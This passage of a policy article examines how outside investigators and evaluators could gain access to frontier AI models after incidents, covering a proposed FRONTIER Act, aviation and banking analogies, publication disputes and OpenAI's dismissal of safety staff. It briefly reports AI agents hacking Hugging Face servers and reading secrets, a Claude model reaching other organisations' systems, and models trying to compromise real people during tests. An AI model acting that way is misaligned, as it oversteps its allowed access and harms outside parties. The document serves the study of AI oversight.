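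Developers would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July hack by 23 July. Officials could have ordered an extra assessment immediately, and an auditor already working with OpenAI might have started several days before METR's team arrived on 29 July.

Publication might have been slower under the bill, though. The bill gives a company 30 days to publish a redacted version of a regular assessment. METR submitted its report on 19 August, and it came out on 26 August. If the 30-day rule also applied to an extra assessment, a report finished on 19 August could have stayed private until 18 September.

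Auditors could bring in outside researchers as subcontractors, such as a university team that specialises in reading activations. These researchers would have to meet the same requirements on qualifications, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

It is less clear whether auditors could demand the weights. The bill would entitle them to materials, records, personnel, systems and other information they reasonably need, but it does not list weights. Weights do appear in a passage that would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers, including duties to give auditors access to "model weights, training data, source code". A company could argue that Congress would have named weights in the first list if it had meant to include them. Auditors could reply that "systems" covers a running model and that they cannot judge some risks without its activations. The passage on states could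 also weaken the California and Illinois laws, depending on how courts read "new".

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. This would let the government shut a model down but not force the company to open it up, and a carelessly written order could stop investigators from running the model. The Secretary could avoid this by exempting investigators, since the bill allows orders that apply only to certain people or purposes.

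None of this will help in a crisis in early 2027. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. After it became law, the department would have 180 days to write its rules. Once the first suitable auditor was licensed, companies would have up to a year to hire one.

Another bill, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, goes further on access. It would make developers of the most powerful systems submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill lists weights among the materials the department could request.

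### Crash investigators and bank examiners

Some critics of the Hugging Face investigation wanted outsiders to have the powers of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents. The NTSB can enter a crash site, test the wreckage, inspect records and subpoena witnesses without the airline's consent. It invites the airline and the manufacturer to take part because they know the aircraft best, but excludes their lawyers and insurers. The companies supply facts and can propose conclusions, but the NTSB decides the probable cause.

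The law also protects secrets and encourages people to be honest. The NTSB can release trade secrets only in limited circumstances, and it publishes transcripts of the relevant parts of cockpit conversations but not the recordings. Nobody can use its official report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

Under a similar system, OpenAI would have taken part in the Hugging Face investigation without setting its terms. Its engineers would have explained the logs to investigators working for a public body, which could have hired METR's team or university researchers.

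An airliner crash is public knowledge, and the law requires airliners to carry recorders built to survive one. An AI company may be the only one that knows about an incident, and it decides what to record. Anthropic took seven months to discover that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had reached other organisations' systems. Air crash investigations may also be too slow a model for an AI crisis, since international rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. AI investigators do have the advantage that they can rerun a model thousands of times, if the company has kept it.

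Some bank examiners work on site at the largest US banks all year, so they are already there when trouble starts. Examiners can inspect all of a bank's affairs. A bank can show its regulator legally privileged documents and keep the right to withhold them from others, so it has less reason to hide them from the regulator. Examiners' reports normally stay confidential, which would be a serious drawback in a crisis where the public needs to know whether a company is telling the truth.

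Regulators can restrict a bank's business or take away its charter, but the US does not require a licence to train an AI model. Even with their powers, bank supervisors who had found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it failed in March 2023 did not get them fixed in time.

### The fight over what evaluators can publish

In September 2026, Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI promised them editorial independence days later. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that both companies had sought significant control over publication in private talks. They feared that evaluators working inside the company would take secrets to rivals. The talks also covered having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies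 at once. If that ban had applied to whole organisations and not just individual evaluators, METR could not have accepted its later work at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps the right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose large cuts.

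Anthropic's distinction makes some sense in normal times, since a newcomer is more likely to misread a result or reveal a secret by accident. It would work badly in an emergency that needed specialists new to the company. A virologist brought in to check whether a model could help someone make a weapon would need Anthropic's approval to publish, but METR would not.

The hardest disputes concern facts that are both trade secrets and evidence of danger. For instance, the way a company rewards a model during training may be valuable to rivals and may also explain why the model misbehaved. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

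Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would make the first redactions, but a Commerce Department official could read the original and decide whether they were justified. This is better than letting evaluators complain about redactions they cannot describe. But the official would have 30 days to decide, and in a crisis the public may need an answer within a day or two.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

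Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October. Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact, and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

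OpenAI said the three safety researchers had mishandled sensitive information. It defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the hack.

Korbak gave a different account. He said OpenAI had told him orally that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking to the news site The Information concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model.

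OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who breaks its rules on confidential information. But if the remaining staff do not know what they may share, they will probably tell evaluators less. The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or limiting outside auditors. OpenAI kept working with METR and announced new METR assessments in November, though with a narrow scope.

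SB 53 protects safety employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but not those who report them to an outside evaluator. Legislators could add accredited evaluators to the list.

### Should the law force access?

Unless a company is compelled to give outsiders access, it can choose the scope, the timing and the redactions. OpenAI's technical report says its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios. METR's team could not check either figure because its review was limited to agreed questions. The UK institute could not require Anthropic to submit its latest model for testing, and in September the company declined to do so, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

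Defenders of voluntary access can cite the extra transcripts that OpenAI gave METR's team, but a company with more to hide might have refused to share them.

One objection to forcing a company to open its models is that employees might be less candid if their words could end up in court. Aviation law partly solves this by keeping the NTSB's reports out of damages suits. The FRONTIER Act would do less. It would protect auditors from most lawsuits but give the company no similar protection, and it would let the US attorney general read the full report. The Act's sponsors could copy the aviation rule while still allowing prosecutors to gather their own evidence.

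Outside testing also carries security risks. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in July the UK institute recorded 19 actions in which models tried to compromise real people and organisations during its hacking tests. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These accidents are a good reason to run dangerous tests only in sealed environments, whoever runs them, but a weak reason to keep investigators from reading transcripts or stored activations, which does not involve letting a model act.

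Governments may also lack the expertise to use new powers. Tech Policy Press notes that enforcement is difficult if the only people who can audit AI systems work for the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors and propose a body to oversee them under government-approved standards. Several of these researchers work for organisations that would do the auditing, so they have an interest in the proposal. They also concede that no law can yet enable auditors to rule out significant deception by the company. That would require the highest of their four levels of assurance, and neither of the top two is feasible today.

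Some people fear what governments would do with this power. Nolan (2026) reports that Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank, has described the White House's secret framework as a "de facto licensing regime", and that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee AI so that the public can question its decisions. If security agencies controlled all access, independent researchers could end up with less than they have now. A law could guard against this by setting public criteria for who may investigate and requiring officials to explain any refusal.

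Compelling a company by law would add little in the first hours of an emergency if the company was already cooperating. It would matter if the company refused to admit outside researchers, or wanted to delete or lock away the model they needed to run. A narrow law could deal with both problems by requiring companies to preserve any model involved in a serious incident and to admit investigators whom a public body had cleared in advance.
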